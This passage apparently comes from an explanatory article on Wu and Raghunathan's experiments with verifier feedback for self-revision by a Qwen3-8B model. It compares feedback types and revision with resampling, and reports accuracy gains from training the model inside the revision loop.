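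A better verifier can help by judging more accurately whether an answer is right or by explaining more usefully what is wrong. To isolate the effect of the explanation, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verifier's verdicts with correct ones from the answer key. Written feedback from the untrained verifier improved the revisions by 5.2 points over a bare message that the solution appeared to be incorrect, and feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2.

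Wu and Raghunathan also compared revision with resampling, in which the model wrote as many independent answers as the revision loop would have produced and the same verifier chose one that it accepted. Revision did better than resampling for the original Qwen3-8B, but worse for a version that had received further reinforcement learning on first answers alone. They attribute the worse result to this version never having learned to use feedback. The comparison matches the number of answers but not the number of tokens, and revision prompts are longer.

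Finally, they trained that version inside the loop, rewarding it for the correctness of its last answer. The table shows accuracy on both sets of problems combined.

| Training of the answering model | First answer | After 20 rounds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on first answers | 23.7 | 30.4 | 6.7 |
| The same, then in the loop with its own feedback | 29.8 | 39.4 | 9.6 |
| The same, then in the loop with the trained verifier | 31.2 | 43.3 | 12.1 |

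Of the 12.9 points between the top and bottom final scores, 7.5 come from better first answers and 5.4 from larger gains during revision. The loop again improved first answers most, as Kang and colleagues would expect, but here it also improved the ability to revise. Continuing the original reinforcement learning for the same number of steps brought no improvement.

These problems suit revision unusually well, because a model that starts at 24% accuracy breaks even when its correction rate is only about a third of its introduction rate. Wu and Raghunathan tested only questions that the original model usually or always got wrong, so their results don't show how often the trained verifier would lead the model to abandon correct answers to questions it usually gets right.
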